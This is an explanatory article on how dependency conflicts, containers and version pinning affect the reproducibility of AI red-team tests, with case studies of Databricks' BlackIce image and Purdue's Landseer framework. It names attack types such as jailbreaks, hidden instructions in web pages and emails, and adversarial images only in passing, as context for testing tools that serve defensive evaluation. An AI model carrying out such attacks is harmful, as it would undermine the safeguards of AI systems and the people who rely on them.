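# Dependency Conflicts, Runtime Environments and the Reproducibility of AI Security Tests

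## How software environments enter an AI security test

In an AI security test, or red-team evaluation, testers attack an AI system and score the attempts to find out how often they succeed. An attack may be a prompt intended to make a chatbot break its safety rules (a jailbreak), a web page with hidden instructions for an AI agent, or a photograph altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that count as successful. For example, 60 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 30%.

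The rate that an AI security test reports depends on the runtime environment as well as the model under attack, though people tend to read it as a property of the model. The environment consists of the language interpreter, software packages, system libraries, drivers, hardware and any outside services that the test calls. Different organisations maintain these parts and release new versions on their own schedules, so tools that a tester wants to use together often need incompatible versions of the same package. A test repeated some months later may also fail, or give a different rate, even though nobody has changed the test itself.

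### One attack prompt, from harness to scorer

Most tests have the same basic parts. The harness is the program that sends the attacks, the target is the model or AI system that receives them, and the scorer is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, follows this pattern. Microsoft describes a PyRIT attack as taking a prompt, passing it through optional converters (which might translate or rephrase it), sending it to a target and having the result scored. *Key Concepts and Classes*, the reference for the garak scanner now maintained by NVIDIA, calls the interface to the target a "generator" and the scorer a "detector".

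Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model on their own server will answer a forbidden question sent in an unusual text encoding. The harness, a Python program, starts first and needs a Python version within a certain range. The installation notes in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* specify Python 3.11 to 3.14, while Microsoft's *Local Installation with Conda/Python* specifies 3.10 to 3.13 for PyRIT. The harness then loads its dependencies, the packages it needs to run. Depscope's package index entry *garak* lists 58 dependencies for version 0.14.1. They include client libraries for several commercial model providers, torch (the package name of the machine-learning framework PyTorch), and transformers, a library that loads models locally.

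A client library wraps the encoded question in a network request and sends it to the model-serving software. That software turns the text into tokens, runs the model on a graphics processor (GPU) and picks the words of the reply. NVIDIA distributes a version of garak that requires the model to be running already as a separate service. Its sample configuration sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the reply is, to 0.1 and caps the reply at 150 tokens. These settings are as much a part of the test as the prompt, because a reply cut off at 150 tokens may end before the part the scorer checks.

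The serving software runs on top of other layers. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the deep learning stack into application, library, runtime and driver, operating system or container, and hardware layers. The runtime and driver layer contains the GPU driver and the NVIDIA libraries CUDA and cuDNN, which frameworks such as PyTorch use to run on the GPU.

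When a test targets a commercial model through a remote API, the software that runs the model is on the provider's machines. The tester controls a client library, a key and a model name, and cannot directly see the rest. Some targets add other software. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists browser automation as one way to reach a complete application, and a test that uses it also depends on the browser.

The harness stores the model's reply and passes it to the scorer. A scorer that searches for a fixed phrase needs little beyond the interpreter, while one that runs a trained classifier needs a machine-learning framework and perhaps a GPU. PyRIT's scorers can also call a target of their own, so a language model may judge the reply. The test then depends on a second model with its own client library and serving software.

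### How an installer searches for compatible versions

The standard installer for Python packages is pip, which downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Each package lists its own dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions, and the installer has to find one set of versions that meets every requirement. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, pip starts without the full list of dependencies. It picks the newest version of the package the user asked for, reads that version's requirements, picks the newest version of each required package, and so on. If a choice conflicts with an earlier one, pip backtracks by discarding part of its work and trying another version. If no combination fits, it stops with a ResolutionImpossible error.

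An invented example shows how this can happen. A tester wants two attack tools that both use a numerical library, here "numlib":

```
tool-a 1.4   requires   numlib >=1.20, <2
tool-b 3.0   requires   numlib >=2
```

Tool A requires a numlib version below 2, such as 1.26, while tool B requires version 2 or later, such as 2.3. No release of numlib can meet both requirements. This is a dependency conflict, a state in which no single set of versions satisfies every program in the environment.

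The result depends on how the tester specified the version of tool B. If the request was for exactly tool-b 3.0, the installation fails. If it allowed any version, pip may select an older release, such as 2.7, that accepts numlib 1.26. The installation then succeeds, but the tester gets an older attack tool than intended, possibly with fewer attacks or a different scorer.

Programmers call this a diamond dependency, because one project depends on two packages that both depend on a third. As *dependency resolution methods* (2026) recounts, Di Cosmo and colleagues proved in 2005 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real collections of packages are much easier to resolve than the worst case. Astral, which makes the newer Python installer uv, reports in *Resolver internals* that most searches need no backtracking. When uv does hit a conflict, it records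 the cause. For example, if version 2 of package a needs version 1 of package c, and version 2 of package b needs version 2 of c, uv records that those versions of a and b are incompatible and does not try them together again.

A search for compatible package versions can have more than one valid result. Astral gives the example of two packages whose newest versions require incompatible versions of a shared library. The installer may choose the newest version of the first package and an older version of the second, or the reverse, and different algorithms may choose differently. Two testers who start from the same list of requirements can therefore end up attacking a model with different software.

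Python normally cannot hold both versions of numlib at once, which makes the search harder. When a program imports a package, Python looks it up by name in a table of loaded modules, which does not list version numbers. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how uv solves dependencies so fast* gives the example of vLLM, a program that serves language models, and LangChain, a library for building applications on them. If vLLM requires version 2 of the package Pydantic and an old LangChain requires version 1, no version satisfies both. Packages also share one install location on disk, as the installation guide for PSY-TaLiRo, another Python tool, explains, so only the last version installed remains.

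### Node.js: nested packages, shared hosts

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, lets different versions of the same package coexist. Its installer, npm, can place a package's dependencies in a folder inside that package's own folder. When code imports numlib, Node.js searches the nearest such folder first and then moves outwards. In the invented example, tool A would load numlib 1 from its own folder and tool B would load numlib 2 from its own, so the two would not conflict.

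Nesting does not apply to Node.js itself, however. Each running program uses one version of Node.js, so if one tool needs an old release and another needs a new one, the tester must install both and have a way to switch between them. This affects Python users too. PyRIT is a Python toolkit, but anyone who builds it from source also needs Node.js for its web interface, and Microsoft's guide recommends version 18 or higher.

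Peer dependencies cause the other common clash. A plug-in usually has to work with the project's existing copy of a host program, since a private copy would be useless to it. Its author declares the host as a "peer" and lists the supported versions. If one plug-in supports only version 1 of a testing framework and another supports only version 2, they cannot share a host, and recent versions of npm normally won't install them together.

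### Why AI security tools clash so often

AI security testing is more prone to dependency conflicts than other large Python projects because it combines software from different periods. Researchers wrote many attacks on image classifiers in the late 2010s, using frameworks of that time such as TensorFlow 1. Each framework release works only with certain versions of other software. Huang and colleagues cite the official build of TensorFlow 2.0, which required version 10.0 of the CUDA toolkit, so developers who had 10.1 needed to rebuild TensorFlow themselves. Projects often have to meet the requirements of two frameworks at once. In *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks*, El aoun, Tidjon and colleagues (2022) found that 45.85% of the open-source projects they examined used at least two deep-learning libraries.

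Tools for attacking language models have the opposite problem because they depend on client libraries that change every few days. In August 2026 OpenAI released version 3.0.0 of its Python library. *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0* (2026), a developer's post on the company's forum, noted that the release replaced httpx, the package that handles web requests, with a fork named httpx2, and no longer ran on Python 3.9. The programmer Simon Willison maintains llm, a command-line tool that garak can use to reach a model. He published a quick fix on 21 August and a fuller release the next day that moved to the new library and to httpx2 (Willison, 2026, *llm 0.33*). By 28 October the OpenAI library had reached version 3.41.0, roughly one minor version every two days (OpenAI, 2026).

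If a tool's author stops keeping up with such changes, the tool soon conflicts with other packages in the same environment. In another forum post, *Conflict between langchain-openai and openai==1.3.5 in Pipenv*, a developer could not install LangChain's newer OpenAI adapter alongside version 1.3.5 of the OpenAI library, which their code relied on.

Compiled packages also limit which machines a tool can run on. Packages such as torch contain machine code, and their publishers build separate files for each combination of Python version, operating system and processor. Astral notes that torch has no source release, so installation fails on any combination without a prebuilt file. Other packages link directly to torch's machine code. Their developers can build them against a range of torch versions, but each build runs only with the version it was built for.

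The GPU also limits which software versions can use it, but pip's search does not cover the card or its driver. Huang and colleagues describe a developer who had installed TensorFlow, Python and CUDA but could not use the GPU. The card's compute capability, NVIDIA's measure of which functions a card supports, was 2.1, and that version of TensorFlow required at least 3.0.

### Keeping programs apart and recording versions

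The simplest remedy is a virtual environment, a separate directory of Python packages for each project. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Install packages in a virtual environment using pip and venv* describes it as an isolated Python installation that the user switches into and out of. With separate environments, tool A and tool B each have their own copy of numlib. NVIDIA also suggests a separate environment for garak in its instructions for installing it from source. The instructions use Conda, a package manager that can also install a chosen Python version. A virtual environment does not isolate the operating system, the GPU driver or a remote model. Tools in separate environments also can't run inside one Python process, so they have to exchange results through files or network calls.

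Containers isolate more, so two containers on one machine can have different Python versions, Node.js versions and system libraries. Each container is an isolated running copy of an image, which is a stored snapshot of a file system containing a program and everything it needs from the system libraries upwards. A program such as Docker starts containers from the image, and the instructions for building the image are in a Dockerfile. Microsoft offers a preconfigured container to people who work on PyRIT, and the toolkit BlackIce bundles fourteen security tools in a single image. On Linux, containers share the host machine's kernel, and for GPU work they normally use its GPU driver too. A saved image keeps its files, but rebuilding it from the same Dockerfile may produce different ones.

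Pinning means naming the exact version of a dependency, as in `numlib==1.26.4`, instead of accepting a range. It has to cover every part of the test that can change separately. For example, Microsoft's *Install PyRIT Library* warns that PyRIT's example notebooks must match the installed version of the toolkit. If a project pins only the packages it names directly, their dependencies can still change, which can be dangerous. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that on 24 March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many model providers, and two releases on PyPI contained code that stole passwords and API keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the exposed users included those whose projects had installed it as an unpinned indirect dependency. Users of the official Docker image, which had pinned dependencies, were safe. However, pinning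 preserves old flaws along with old behaviour, and two tools that each require an exact version are more likely to conflict than two that accept a range.

A lock file pins the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. It often also records a hash, a short fingerprint that lets the installer detect an altered file. The search for compatible versions then happens once, and later installations use the recorded versions. This works only if a package's requirements stay the same. Astral describes a case in which package A, built from source on one machine, requires version 2 of B, but the same release of A, built on another machine, requires version 3 of B and a new package C. The installation fails because the lock file contains neither version 3 of B nor C. Even a sound lock file covers only packages, not the GPU driver or the model behind an API.

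### When a repeated test counts as the same test

Isolation and version records help others repeat a result, and researchers distinguish two ways of doing so. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, uses the definitions of the US National Academies. Computational reproducibility means that an independent team obtains consistent results with the same data, code and computational environment. Replicability concerns the same research question studied with different methods and newly collected data. Rerunning the original prompts, harness and scorer against the same model in the same environment tests reproducibility, while writing new jailbreak prompts and judging the replies by hand tests replicability.

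Results can be "consistent" without being identical. Olszewski and colleagues reserve the term bit-wise reproducibility for exactly equal numbers, and they note that fields with some randomness, such as machine learning, relax that standard slightly. They also warn that a reproduction carries over any errors in the code. If a scorer counts polite refusals as successful attacks, every faithful rerun will repeat the mistake. When the model is remote, the tester also cannot supply "the same environment", because most of it belongs to the provider.

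A repeat fails most visibly when a package conflict, a missing compiled file or an unsupported GPU stops the test from running. Huang and colleagues studied 446 dependency bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and traced 79.8% of them to violated constraints between pieces of software or hardware. Most of the bugs led to crashes. A crash at least prevents a false result, but its cause can be hard to find. In 50.9% of the cases, the fault showed up in a different dependency from the one that had introduced it, so the error message may point to the wrong place.

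A test may also run to the end but give a different result. In the same collection, 23 bugs (5.2%) appeared as abnormal behaviour, such as strange accuracy figures or unexpected return values. The true share is probably higher, since developers ask for help with problems they have noticed, and a small shift in a score is easy to miss. In an AI security test, a new version of the serving software might round numbers differently, which could change a few words in some replies and reduce the number of successful attacks from 60 out of 200 to 54. Both runs would still measure how often the attacks succeed, each in its own environment.

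A test that runs but measures the wrong thing is worse than one that fails to run. Suppose that after a client library update, 50 of the 200 requests never reach the model. The harness stores an empty reply for each, and the scorer, which looks for forbidden content, finds none and records 50 failed attacks. If 30% of the other 150 attacks succeed, the harness counts 45 successes in 200 attempts and reports a success rate of 22.5%, which makes the model look more resistant than before. Dividing by the 150 attacks that arrived gives 30% again, but a tester can make that correction only if the harness logs failed requests separately from refusals.

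## BlackIce: fourteen security tools in one container image

BlackIce is an open-source container image with fourteen AI security tools installed. The AI red team at Databricks, a cloud data and machine learning company, built it so that testers would not have to resolve conflicts between the tools. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes it as "a reproducible, version-pinned Docker image". Testers start a container from the image, on their own computer or in the cloud, and run the tools from the command line.

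Kaplan and colleagues took the idea for BlackIce from Kali Linux, a version of Linux for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system). Kali comes with many security tools already configured, and they credit its wide adoption to the set-up work this saves. The comparison fits the problem of installing tools better than the problem of reproducing results, because a penetration tester often needs only one attack that works, while an AI security test usually produces a rate, which a small software change can shift.

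To choose the tools, the team talked to practitioners and read red-teaming guidelines, AI developers' published reports on tests of their own models, and the results of attack competitions. They then compared the selection with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and with Databricks' own security framework. The image covers jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails and documents, data leaks, invented facts, altered inputs that fool image classifiers, and model files that contain malicious code. It therefore has to hold both attack libraries for classifiers and tools for chatbots, which their developers wrote for different generations of machine-learning software.

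### The case against separate environments

Instead of using BlackIce, a tester could keep a separate runtime environment for each tool. Kaplan and colleagues accept that this is possible but see three drawbacks, one of which is repeated configuration. The tester has to set up fourteen environments, switch between them during the assessment, and do the same on the next machine.

Separate environments also make it harder to combine tools, because a tester can't simply write a script that takes an attack from one tool and a scorer from another.

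The remaining drawback concerns notebooks, which are documents that hold code and its results together. Cloud notebook services typically provide one Python interpreter per kernel, the process that runs a notebook's code, so a tester who keeps ten tools in ten environments can import only one of the tools into a given notebook. Databricks sells such a service, which is probably why its red team ranked the problem so high.

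Kaplan and colleagues give no figures for these problems, such as hours spent on installation. The first is easy to believe, because a dependency fault often shows up in a different package from the one that caused it. The other two follow from how Python finds packages.

### How the build installs each tool

The team sorts the tools by how people use them. A static tool runs from the command line and requires little programming knowledge. With Garak, for example, the tester types a command that specifies a model and a set of attacks. A dynamic tool, such as PyRIT, offers similar tests but also lets the tester write Python code for custom attacks.

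The Dockerfile has four lists near the top, and a tool's place in them determines how the build installs it. With invented tools and versions, and in simplified notation, they might contain:

```
PYTHON_TOOLS   tool-a 1.4       own virtual environment, from PyPI
SYSTEM_TOOLS   tool-b 3.0       shared Python environment
GIT_TOOLS      tool-c 9f2c1ab   from its Git repository
NODEJS_TOOLS   tool-d 0.7       own Node.js project, from npm
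```

By default, a Python tool comes from PyPI and gets its own virtual environment. The SYSTEM_TOOLS and GIT_TOOLS lists override that default. Every entry has an exact version. For tool C, the version is a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the source code and may point to code that no numbered release contains.

The build then processes the tools one at a time. In Kaplan and colleagues' flowchart, it first checks whether a tool belongs in the shared environment and, if not, creates an isolated one. It downloads the tool from PyPI or npm, or copies the repository from GitHub. Next it applies any patches and installs the tool. Finally, it installs a list of shared requirements and creates links to the tools' commands.

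Those links let a tester run a static tool without switching environments. When the tester types a command for garak, the operating system follows a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to a short wrapper script. The script's first line gives the location of the Python interpreter in garak's own environment. The system starts that interpreter, which finds garak's packages, and the script passes the tester's options to garak. The next command can start Giskard, another scanner, with different versions of the same packages.

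Dynamic tools share the image's global Python environment. Where their requirements conflict, someone has to work out which package versions to set in `global_requirements.txt`. In the earlier example, tool A needs numlib below 2 and tool B needs numlib 2 or later. They do not conflict under the lists above because tool A has its own environment. If a tester moved tool A to SYSTEM_TOOLS, the shared file would have to specify one numlib version. The tester could choose numlib 1.26 and go back to tool B 2.7, or keep numlib 2 and test whether tool A works despite its stated requirement.

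Testers can also change a tool's code before the build installs it by placing a patch in a directory for that tool, either as a file of line-by-line changes or as a Python module. Kaplan and colleagues mention using patches to add a custom client for a model that the tool cannot reach, or to have CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark for unsafe code and malware, give the target a system prompt about security (a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages).

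Giskard had no command-line interface, so Databricks wrote one and classed the tool as static. The image also includes biasforge, a Databricks program that generates prompts to test a model for bias and evaluates the replies, in addition to the fourteen tools below.

| Tool | Maker | Source | Type by definition | Location in BlackIce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval Harness | EleutherAI | GitHub | static | own Python environment |
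| Promptfoo | Promptfoo | npm | static | own Node.js project |
| garak | NVIDIA | PyPI | static | own Python environment |
| Giskard | Giskard | PyPI | static | own Python environment |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | GitHub | static | own Python environment |
| Promptmap | independent developer | GitHub | static | own Python environment |
| FuzzyAI | CyberArk | GitHub | static | own Python environment |
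| Fickling | Trail of Bits | PyPI | static | own Python environment |
| CleverHans | CleverHans Lab | GitHub | dynamic | own Python environment |
| ART | IBM | PyPI | dynamic | own Python environment |
| EasyEdit | ZJUNLP | GitHub | dynamic | own Python environment |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | PyPI | dynamic | shared Python environment |
| Rigging | Dreadnode | PyPI | dynamic | shared Python environment |
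| Judges | Quotient AI | PyPI | dynamic | shared Python environment |

CleverHans, ART and EasyEdit are exceptions to the rule. CleverHans and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) are libraries of attacks on classifiers and other machine-learning models, while EasyEdit changes facts stored inside a language model. All three let users write their own Python code, so by the team's definition they belong in the shared environment. But Kaplan and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "legacy requirements" clashed with modern tools such as PyRIT, so the team treated them as static tools and gave each its own virtual environment.

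### A clash between EasyEdit and PyRIT

The footnote does not name the packages that clashed, but the published requirements of EasyEdit and PyRIT contain at least one conflict, over the version of the transformers library. EasyEdit's developers added support for the Mistral-7B model on 24 January 2024. In the project's README, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, they told users who wanted to edit a Mistral model to install transformers 4.34.0 manually. Microsoft's requirements for PyRIT, as recorded on 26 March 2024 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, specified version 4.36.0 or later.

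```
EasyEdit, for Mistral models   transformers ==4.34.0   24 January 2024
PyRIT                          transformers >=4.36.0   26 March 2024
```

No version of transformers satisfies both lines. If a tester put both in one requirements list, pip would stop with a ResolutionImpossible error. Someone following the README could easily miss the problem, because the README gives the instruction as a separate command. If PyRIT is already installed, the command makes pip replace the newer transformers with 4.34.0. Pip prints a message about the conflict but leaves 4.34.0 in place. PyRIT may then crash when it needs a function that 4.34.0 lacks, or it may run normally if the test never uses transformers.

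EasyEdit's instruction was probably stricter than necessary. The word "update" in the README's instruction to update transformers to 4.34.0 suggests that the developers meant it as a minimum, and EasyEdit might have edited Mistral models equally well with a later release. But the command specifies that exact version, and a tester who uses another has to check the results.

The conflict also depends on which model the tester wants to edit. On 24 April 2024, EasyEdit's developers announced that the tool could now use ROME, a method for rewriting a single stored fact, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They advised users to move to transformers 4.40.0, a version that PyRIT accepted. A tester who followed EasyEdit's instructions exactly for both Mistral and Llama 3 would have needed two environments for EasyEdit alone.

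These requirements are more than a year older than the BlackIce paper, which does not list the team's pinned versions. The transformers conflict is therefore only an example of what the team may have faced. PyRIT's 2024 list also required exactly version 2.1.2 of torch and version 1.13.0 of a Microsoft package for the Azure cloud service. Any library that needed a different torch release could not have shared an environment with that version of PyRIT.

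The word "legacy" fits CleverHans and ART better than EasyEdit. EasyEdit's developers started the project in March 2023 and first released it that July, a little over two years before Kaplan and colleagues described its requirements as outdated.

In July 2026 EasyEdit became compatible with version 5 of transformers, though its README still gives the old instruction for Mistral models. Microsoft's PyRIT, at version 0.13.0 in April 2026, also still depended on transformers. Recent releases of the two tools might now work in one environment. To find out, Databricks would have to try installing them together again and then run both, since a successful installation can still leave a tool broken.

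### What isolation costs the tester

With those three exceptions, the shared environment holds only PyRIT, Rigging and Judges. Promptfoo has a Node.js project, and the other ten tools have their own Python environments. The build handles the repeated configuration but solves the other two problems for only a minority of the tools. A notebook that uses the global interpreter can import three of the fourteen tools and must run the rest as external commands.

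A tester might want to alter a fact in a Mistral model with EasyEdit and then attack the altered model with PyRIT. EasyEdit's editing function returns the new model as an object in memory. If both tools ran in the same environment, a short script could pass that object to a custom PyRIT target. In BlackIce, the tester has to save the altered model to disk from EasyEdit's environment, then either load it in the shared environment or start a separate program to serve it.

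Moving the model between environments also affects what the test measures. In the versions from early 2024, EasyEdit would alter the model with transformers 4.34.0, and PyRIT's environment might load it with 4.36.0 or later. EasyEdit's developers warn that editing results "may fluctuate slightly" with the transformers version and the GPU model. A test that uses both tools thus depends on two versions of transformers, and a later tester needs a record of both.

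A tester can still write Python for ART, CleverHans or EasyEdit by starting the interpreter in that library's environment, but can no longer combine the library directly with PyRIT. This hardly matters for many tests. Someone who runs garak, then Promptfoo, and compares the two reports doesn't need a shared Python process, and the tools can read each other's output files because they run in one container. It matters more to a tester who wants attacks to respond to each other, for example in a script that uses each chatbot reply to choose the next change ART makes to an image.

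Virtual environments within one image are also limited to the Python versions installed there, whereas separate containers can each have their own. Kaplan and colleagues describe no second Python version in BlackIce, and if the image has only one, every Python tool has to support it. Current releases of garak and PyRIT both run on Python 3.11 to 3.13, so any of those versions would suit both. A library that runs only on Python 3.7 would need another interpreter or its own container. The research framework Landseer uses separate containers for machine-learning defences.

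Even so, isolating the three libraries was a reasonable choice. The alternative was to force old and new tools onto one set of versions, which can change a tool's behaviour without producing an error. Putting EasyEdit in the shared environment with a newer version of transformers might have saved the tester a file transfer, but EasyEdit's developers had not checked its editing results with that version.

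### How far the image makes results reproducible

Kaplan and colleagues call the image reproducible, but they report no experiment that compares results, such as the success rates of the same attack on two machines or on two dates. Their evaluation only maps the tools to categories of risk, so readers can judge the claim only from the image's design.

The design does remove one common source of differences. Two teams that start from the same saved image have the same tool releases and Python packages, so they run the same scoring code wherever the scorer is part of the tool. Without a shared version, results can change with the code. In November 2024, EasyEdit's developers revised a table of published results after improving one editing method and fixing errors in the code for two others, ROME and MEMIT. The revised results were better. Two teams could have reported different figures for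 the same method on the same model if one tested before the changes and the other after, which pinning the same commit would have prevented.

The shared image helps most when a tester compares two models on the same day. If a scorer wrongly counts some polite refusals as successes, but does so equally often for both models, the difference between their success rates will still be roughly right. The comparison fails if one model's style of refusal triggers the mistake more often. This can happen with garak, because its result depends heavily on its scorer.

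Rebuilding the image may not reproduce the original, even from the same Dockerfile. The Dockerfile pins the fourteen tools, and the shared requirements file covers packages for which the dynamic tools need different versions. Kaplan and colleagues describe no lock file for the isolated tools' dependencies. If those tools accept a range of versions, a build in 2026 can install newer packages than a build in 2025. Large studies have measured how often rebuilt images differ or fail, and a tester can avoid both problems by keeping the original image.

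Some of the attacks can change between runs, even inside an identical container. Garak and CyberSecEval use predefined sets of prompts, so pinning the tool's version largely fixes what it sends. But Promptfoo generates attacks to suit the application under test, and biasforge writes prompts for an objective the tester specifies. If a language model writes those prompts, two runs may send different ones. The tester can prevent this by saving the first run's prompts and reusing them.

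The image also leaves out much of the runtime environment, including any commercial model behind an API and the host's GPU and driver. EasyEdit's warning about different GPU models therefore applies equally to BlackIce.

A tool in BlackIce may also differ from its official release. For example, the patch that Kaplan and colleagues suggest for CyberSecEval would change the test conditions. Suppose a model produces unsafe code in 60 of 200 attempts with the official release, and in 40 of 200 after a patch adds a system prompt about security. Two testers would then report 30% and 20% for the same model and the same CyberSecEval version. The patch is legitimate, since a company may want to test its model with the system prompt it uses in its product, but anyone who compares the two figures needs to know about the patch.

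The shared requirements file can have a similar effect that is harder to notice. If it gives PyRIT a package version outside the range Microsoft specified, PyRIT may work normally, crash or behave slightly differently, but its own version number stays the same. The default settings of the command-line interface that Databricks wrote for Giskard may also differ from those a Python user would choose. To describe such a test properly, a report has to name the BlackIce image and any patches along with the tool's version.

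### The image and its repository in 2026

Databricks announced BlackIce to a wider public on 21 January 2026, three months after the paper, according to *Caelin Kaplan*, an author page on the company's website. The company later included it in a conference session for beginners, where the presenters planned to run garak from BlackIce on a one-machine cluster. In the session notes, Databricks promises "Five minutes to deploy", a convenience that fits the toolkit's original purpose.

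*Databricks joins the Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cummiskey, Pere-Perez et al., 2026), published in the week of the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, again describes a set of fourteen tools and reports more than 6,000 downloads. It adds that the image has reached teams that could not have assembled the tools on their own. The download count does not establish this, because it does not show who downloaded the image, and automated systems often download the same image many times.

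The tools have changed a lot since the paper. PyRIT was at version 0.13.0 in April 2026, and Microsoft's package page now offers version 1.2.1. Any BlackIce image from 2025 therefore contains a version of PyRIT older than 1.0. A tester needs that older version to repeat a 2025 result, but someone who wants the newest attacks would have to change the PyRIT version in the Dockerfile, resolve any new conflicts with Rigging and Judges, and rebuild the image.

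Downloading the same BlackIce image twice also takes some care. Databricks publishes BlackIce on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, where users normally select an image by its tag, a label that the publisher can move to new contents. On its Docker Hub account, Databricks patches images whose tags end in "-LTS" (long-term support) and treats the others as examples that it does not patch regularly. Ecosyste.ms' *databricksruntime/python* lists the tags of another image from the same account. Databricks had republished seven of that image's "-LTS" tags, ranging from 11.3-LTS to 17.3-LTS, at about the same time. Someone who downloaded 11.3-LTS before and after the change may have received different files under the same tag.

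BlackIce tags without the "-LTS" ending probably change less often than those with it, so known security flaws in their packages may remain. A tester can get the same image each time by recording its digest, a hash of its contents, and downloading by digest instead of by tag.

The build files are in a GitHub repository that Databricks created in 2019 for sample images. Ecosyste.ms' *Databricks Container Services* reproduces the repository's README as of February 2025. In it, the maintainers warned that they did not keep the Dockerfiles on the main branch compatible with every version of the Databricks platform, and did not always update them for new versions. They had also removed the "latest" tag from most of their images, so builds that relied on it needed a new tag. The warning predates BlackIce and may not describe how Databricks maintains the repository today. Recording the repository's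 commit hash is still useful for anyone who plans to rebuild the toolkit later, because the Dockerfile on the main branch may have changed by then.

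## Landseer: one container for each machine-learning defence

To pass a model between isolated tools in BlackIce, a tester has to save it to disk from one environment and load it in another. Landseer, a research framework from Purdue University, automates this exchange of files between defences for machine-learning models and gives each defence its own container image. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer applies several defences to one model, since one defence can weaken another.

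Adversarial training, for example, adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Watermarking plants a hidden pattern that helps the owner recognise a stolen copy. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any single training record. Researchers published the surveyed defences over about twelve years, and their code needs different frameworks, Python versions and CUDA toolkits. Sharma and colleagues concluded that a single runtime environment for all of them was impractical.

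### A reproduction record and three checks

Each defence has to work alone before Landseer combines it with others. For each one, the team records the source paper, a link to the code, the required framework and the results its developers reported. They also record whether the code ran, what results it produced, and which files it reads and writes.

The team needs a baseline result for the defence on its own. Suppose a watermark check succeeds on 70% of the marked images after adversarial training. This is evidence of interference only if the check did better without adversarial training, because the watermarking code may already have been unreliable.

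A defence then goes through three steps. In the reproducibility check, the team runs it in an environment close to the original, with the same data, model, settings and measure of success. The structural check determines where the defence fits in model development. A defence applied before training takes a dataset and returns a dataset, while one applied during training takes a dataset and returns a model. Code that only prints a final score can pass the reproducibility check but fail the structural check, because it doesn't output a dataset or model for the next tool to use. Finally, the team builds a container image with the defence, its dependencies at fixed versions and the reproduction record.

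### Three directories instead of a shared Python process

Every container has the same three directories:

```
/data      files from the earlier stages
/config    model architecture and dataset settings
/output    files that this tool writes
```

In one test, the team combined outlier removal, watermarking and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The first container reads the images, discards suspicious ones and writes the rest to `/output`. Landseer makes those files available to the second container under `/data`. The watermarking tool in that container adds its pattern to some of the images and writes a new dataset. The third container uses this dataset to train a model. The tools never import each other's code, so their package versions cannot conflict.

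This arrangement restores much of the tools' ability to work together, which isolation removes, and it let the team try more than 700 combinations. Some differed only in the order of the tools. When adversarial training followed, removing outliers before adding the watermark gave better results than the reverse, probably because an outlier filter that runs after watermarking discards some of the watermarked images.

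The directories are the same under Docker and Apptainer, a container program for research clusters that restrict what users may do. Landseer also stores each tool's output and reuses it when the tool, settings and input files are the same. Two combinations that start with the same watermarking step can therefore train on the same marked images, so any difference in their results must arise after that step.

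File exchange suits tools that run one after another, but not an attack that chooses each attempt according to the target's last reply.

### What the adapters cost

A container fixes the package versions, but the next tool may still be unable to read its output. The outlier detector in Landseer originally produced a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each suspicious record. The team had to write an adapter that deletes those records and saves the remaining data in a standard format. Sharma and colleagues list the obstacles for each defence, including these:

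| Defence and year | Obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2019 | depended on CUDA 9 | original result not reproduced, but the official code gave usable results |
| Training with noisy labels, 2018 | written for Python 2 | converted to Python 3 |
| Watermarking during training, 2017 | written for the Keras framework | converted to PyTorch |
| Watermarking before training, 2017 | marked the images during training | changed to produce a marked dataset first |
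| Fairness training, 2022 | test set contained only one class | data divided differently |
| Watermarking during training, 2018 | needed old versions of PyTorch and CUDA | left out |
| Explanation of predictions, 2017 | required files were missing | left out |

CUDA 9 was released in 2017, before current NVIDIA cards, and a container on a host with those cards has to use them. The team does not say which part of the CUDA 9 dependency caused the trouble.

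The defences needed very different amounts of adaptation. Three needed little more than a container. Converting one defence from Keras to PyTorch was a much larger change, because it replaced part of the original software that a container is supposed to preserve. Dividing the data differently for the fairness defence changed the test, so the new score is not directly comparable with the published one.

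Landseer excluded two adversarial training methods, from 2017 and 2019, that ran but used frameworks incompatible with the other tools. Separate containers resolved the package conflict, but one framework often cannot load a model saved by another.

Rewriting every tool for a single environment avoids these adapters. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) implements attacks and defences in one PyTorch library, where they can pass models to each other in memory. The team then had to check its versions against the original papers. Under one attack that alters images, its CIFAR-10 model classified 3.8% correctly, close to the 0.8–3.5% in earlier work. An attack that reconstructs training data had about twice the published error, which the team attributes to using two classes instead of eight. A shared library is convenient for new experiments, and one of Amulet's privacy defences later worked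 unchanged on a language model with three billion parameters. A container is better for repeating an old result because it can keep the original code.

### From 35 defences to 11

Sharma and colleagues started with 35 defences and found no public code for 11 of them. They dropped four more, including the only two with unofficial code, because those four worked on tabular data instead of images. That left 20 defences with official code. They reproduced or replicated 14 and dropped six, citing bugs they could not fix. They added 11 defences to Landseer.

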